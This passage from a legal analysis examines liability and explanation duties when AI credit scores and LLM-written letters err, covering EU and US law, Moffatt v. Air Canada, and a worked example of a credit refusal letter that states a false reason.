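Until those duties begin, borrowers in the EU have to rely on other laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency how it had scored her. It told her the score and roughly how scoring worked, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision and that the agency had only supplied information.

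The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

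The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, so it is unclear whether the ruling covers a bank whose staff overturn one low score in five. The ruling could also matter to a hospital that buys risk scores and phones only the patients above a threshold, if not being called affects a patient seriously enough.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerns what the explanation must contain. A phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed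 information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A clear and friendly LLM-written letter explaining a score doesn't meet the "actually applied" standard if its reasons aren't the ones that produced it.

Consumer credit law goes further by letting a borrower ask the lender for a clear explanation and a human review whenever automated processing formed part of the credit assessment, even if a person made the final decision. These rules, set out in Directive 2023/2225, apply from 20 November 2026.

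### When an error injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. Free and open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt.

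The patient who became ill would normally have to prove that the software was defective, that the patient suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in three ways:

1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
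3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

The misread diabetes entry fits these rules well because it is an ordinary software fault. An LLM's description of a 0.40 risk as "unlikely" is a harder case, since the directive does not treat information as a product. The Court ruled earlier, in *KRONE* (C-65/20), that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health advice had injured a reader. A manufacturer might compare an LLM's sentence to that advice. The comparison seems weak because the LLM is software whose function is to write the sentence, but courts have yet to settle the question.

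The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so someone who loses money because of a false credit letter cannot claim compensation under it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that careless use of AI caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for carelessness therefore still depend mostly on each country's own law.

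### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, even if their link to creditworthiness isn't obvious to the applicant.

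The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on how this duty applies to complex algorithms and standard forms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice did not dispute the content of any of the documents. Lawyers can still cite the circulars' reasoning in court, though a lender can now reply that the CFPB no longer endorses them.

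Regulation B also excuses an error if the lender can show that it was mechanical, electronic or clerical, that it was unintentional, and that it happened despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. The lender must also correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. It is unclear whether a reason invented by an LLM counts as an "electronic" error. A bank that never compared its letters with the model's output would find it hard to show that its procedures were reasonable.

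### An airline and its chatbot

The 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerns an organisation's responsibility for what its software tells customers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. That was wrong, and another page of the airline's website gave the correct policy.

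Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, remarking that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

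A small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the tribunal did not examine who had built the chatbot or how it worked. Moffatt didn't need that information because a screenshot of the answer was enough to prove what the airline had told a customer. The technical cause therefore mattered only to the airline and its suppliers.

### A credit letter with the wrong reason

Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants whose estimated probability of default is above 0.10. It runs a well-calibrated model that it bought from a developer, and another firm has connected the model to an LLM that writes the letters. One applicant's probability is 0.14, so the refusal follows the bank's rule. The applicant's SHAP values, in log-odds, are:

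| Input | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Card balance at 92% of the limit | +0.7 |
| Two late payments | +0.4 |
| Five years in the same job | −0.2 |

The average score is −2.7, so this applicant's score is −1.8, which corresponds to 0.14. The LLM writes that the risk is 14% and that the main reason is "your short time in your current job". A loan officer signs the letter.

The number is faithful and the decision is valid, but the reason is false, because the job counted in the applicant's favour. If the balance had been half the limit and its SHAP value +0.1, the score would have been −2.4 and the probability 0.08, low enough for a loan. The applicant could have paid off part of the balance and applied again. Instead, the applicant waits to build up more time in the job and meanwhile borrows €5,000 elsewhere for a year. The interest rate is 20% rather than the bank's 8%, which costs the applicant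 an extra €600.

**The bank** is responsible for giving the explanation. In the EU, consumer credit law requires it to explain the real assessment, and so does the GDPR if the officer's signature was a formality. In the US, the letter breaches Regulation B unless the exception for accidental errors applies. The bank should send a corrected letter in either case.

The lender may also owe compensation for the false reason, but not for the refusal. The applicant would have to show that a correct letter would have prevented the €600 loss, because they could have reduced the balance and would have applied again. A US borrower can also claim punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. In the EU, the GDPR allows claims for financial and other harm caused by a breach of its rules.

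**The model's developer** did nothing wrong and owes the applicant nothing for the letter. But under *SCHUFA*, the developer would owe the applicant its own explanation of the score if it were an outside agency that calculated the score itself and the bank nearly always followed that score.

The firm that connected the systems and the LLM provider would normally be responsible to their customers under their contracts. Which of them caused the error depends on the prompt. If the firm's prompt left out the SHAP values, the firm caused the error, because the LLM had to guess the reasons. If the prompt included them, the LLM made the mistake, although the firm could still have prevented it by using code to write the reasons.

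**The loan officer** should tell the bank what their review involved. They could have caught the error with the SHAP table and time to read it, but not from the letter alone.

The bank would need several records to prove all this:

| Record | Who probably has it | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, inputs and output | Bank | The 0.14 was correct |
| SHAP table | Bank | The card balance was the main reason |
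| Prompt | Connecting firm or bank | Whether the LLM received the SHAP values |
| LLM's original reply and version | Connecting firm or LLM provider | Whether the false reason was already there |
| Review record | Bank | What the officer saw and changed |
| Contracts and warnings about known faults | Bank and suppliers | Who had agreed to test the letters, and who knew of the problem |

The applicant needs only the letter and the SHAP table to prove that the stated reason was false. The other records just help the companies divide the cost. But the applicant has the letter and not the table, so the right to an accurate explanation is especially important here.

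### Should the deployer answer for everything?

There is a good case for holding the deployer responsible. It chose the system and benefits from it, and it is the only company the patient or borrower has dealt with. It can also prevent many errors with little effort, even if it can't repair the LLM. The bank could have compared the reason in each letter with the SHAP table in a few lines of code. A deployer that could avoid liability by blaming its suppliers would have less reason to make such checks.

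The argument against holding the deployer responsible is that it can't find or fix some faults. A hospital can compare an entry with the patient's record, but it can't retrain an LLM or inspect the data behind a model it bought. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that deployers have no authority over the LLM's provider. Deployers can only choose another LLM, negotiate a contract or rely on regulation, and a small clinic has little bargaining power with a large technology company.

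Another reason to share responsibility is that many banks may use the same LLM. Suppose 300 banks each send 10,000 refusal letters a year, and an update to the LLM they all use raises the share of letters with a false reason from 1% to 3%. Each bank sends 200 more false letters a year, which it may not notice, but together they send 60,000 more. The provider could find and fix the fault once for everyone, but it has less reason to look if only the banks pay for the errors.

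When five companies share responsibility, each can blame the other four. Joint liability reduces this problem by letting the injured person claim the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which can then recover the others' shares. The GDPR and the Product Liability Directive both work this way, but a company isn't liable under the GDPR if it wasn't at fault, or under the Directive if its product wasn't defective. An LLM provider might therefore pay none of the applicant's €600.

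The AI Act's duties for suppliers will help deployers only partly. When someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, its original provider must disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing. The European Union added fines for breaking this rule. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires suppliers and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs, but a bank that only buys the finished system isn't a party to that agreement.

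It seems fairest for the deployer to explain the decision and compensate the person first, then recover the money from a supplier if only that supplier could have found or fixed the fault. This requires evidence from the suppliers, and the deployer has the most leverage to demand it before signing the contract. The bank could require the connecting firm to keep every prompt and reply for as long as a borrower can sue, and require notice before the LLM changes. It could also ask for help rerunning disputed letters. If a supplier refuses all of this, a bank that signs anyway accepts liability for errors it will be unable to trace.
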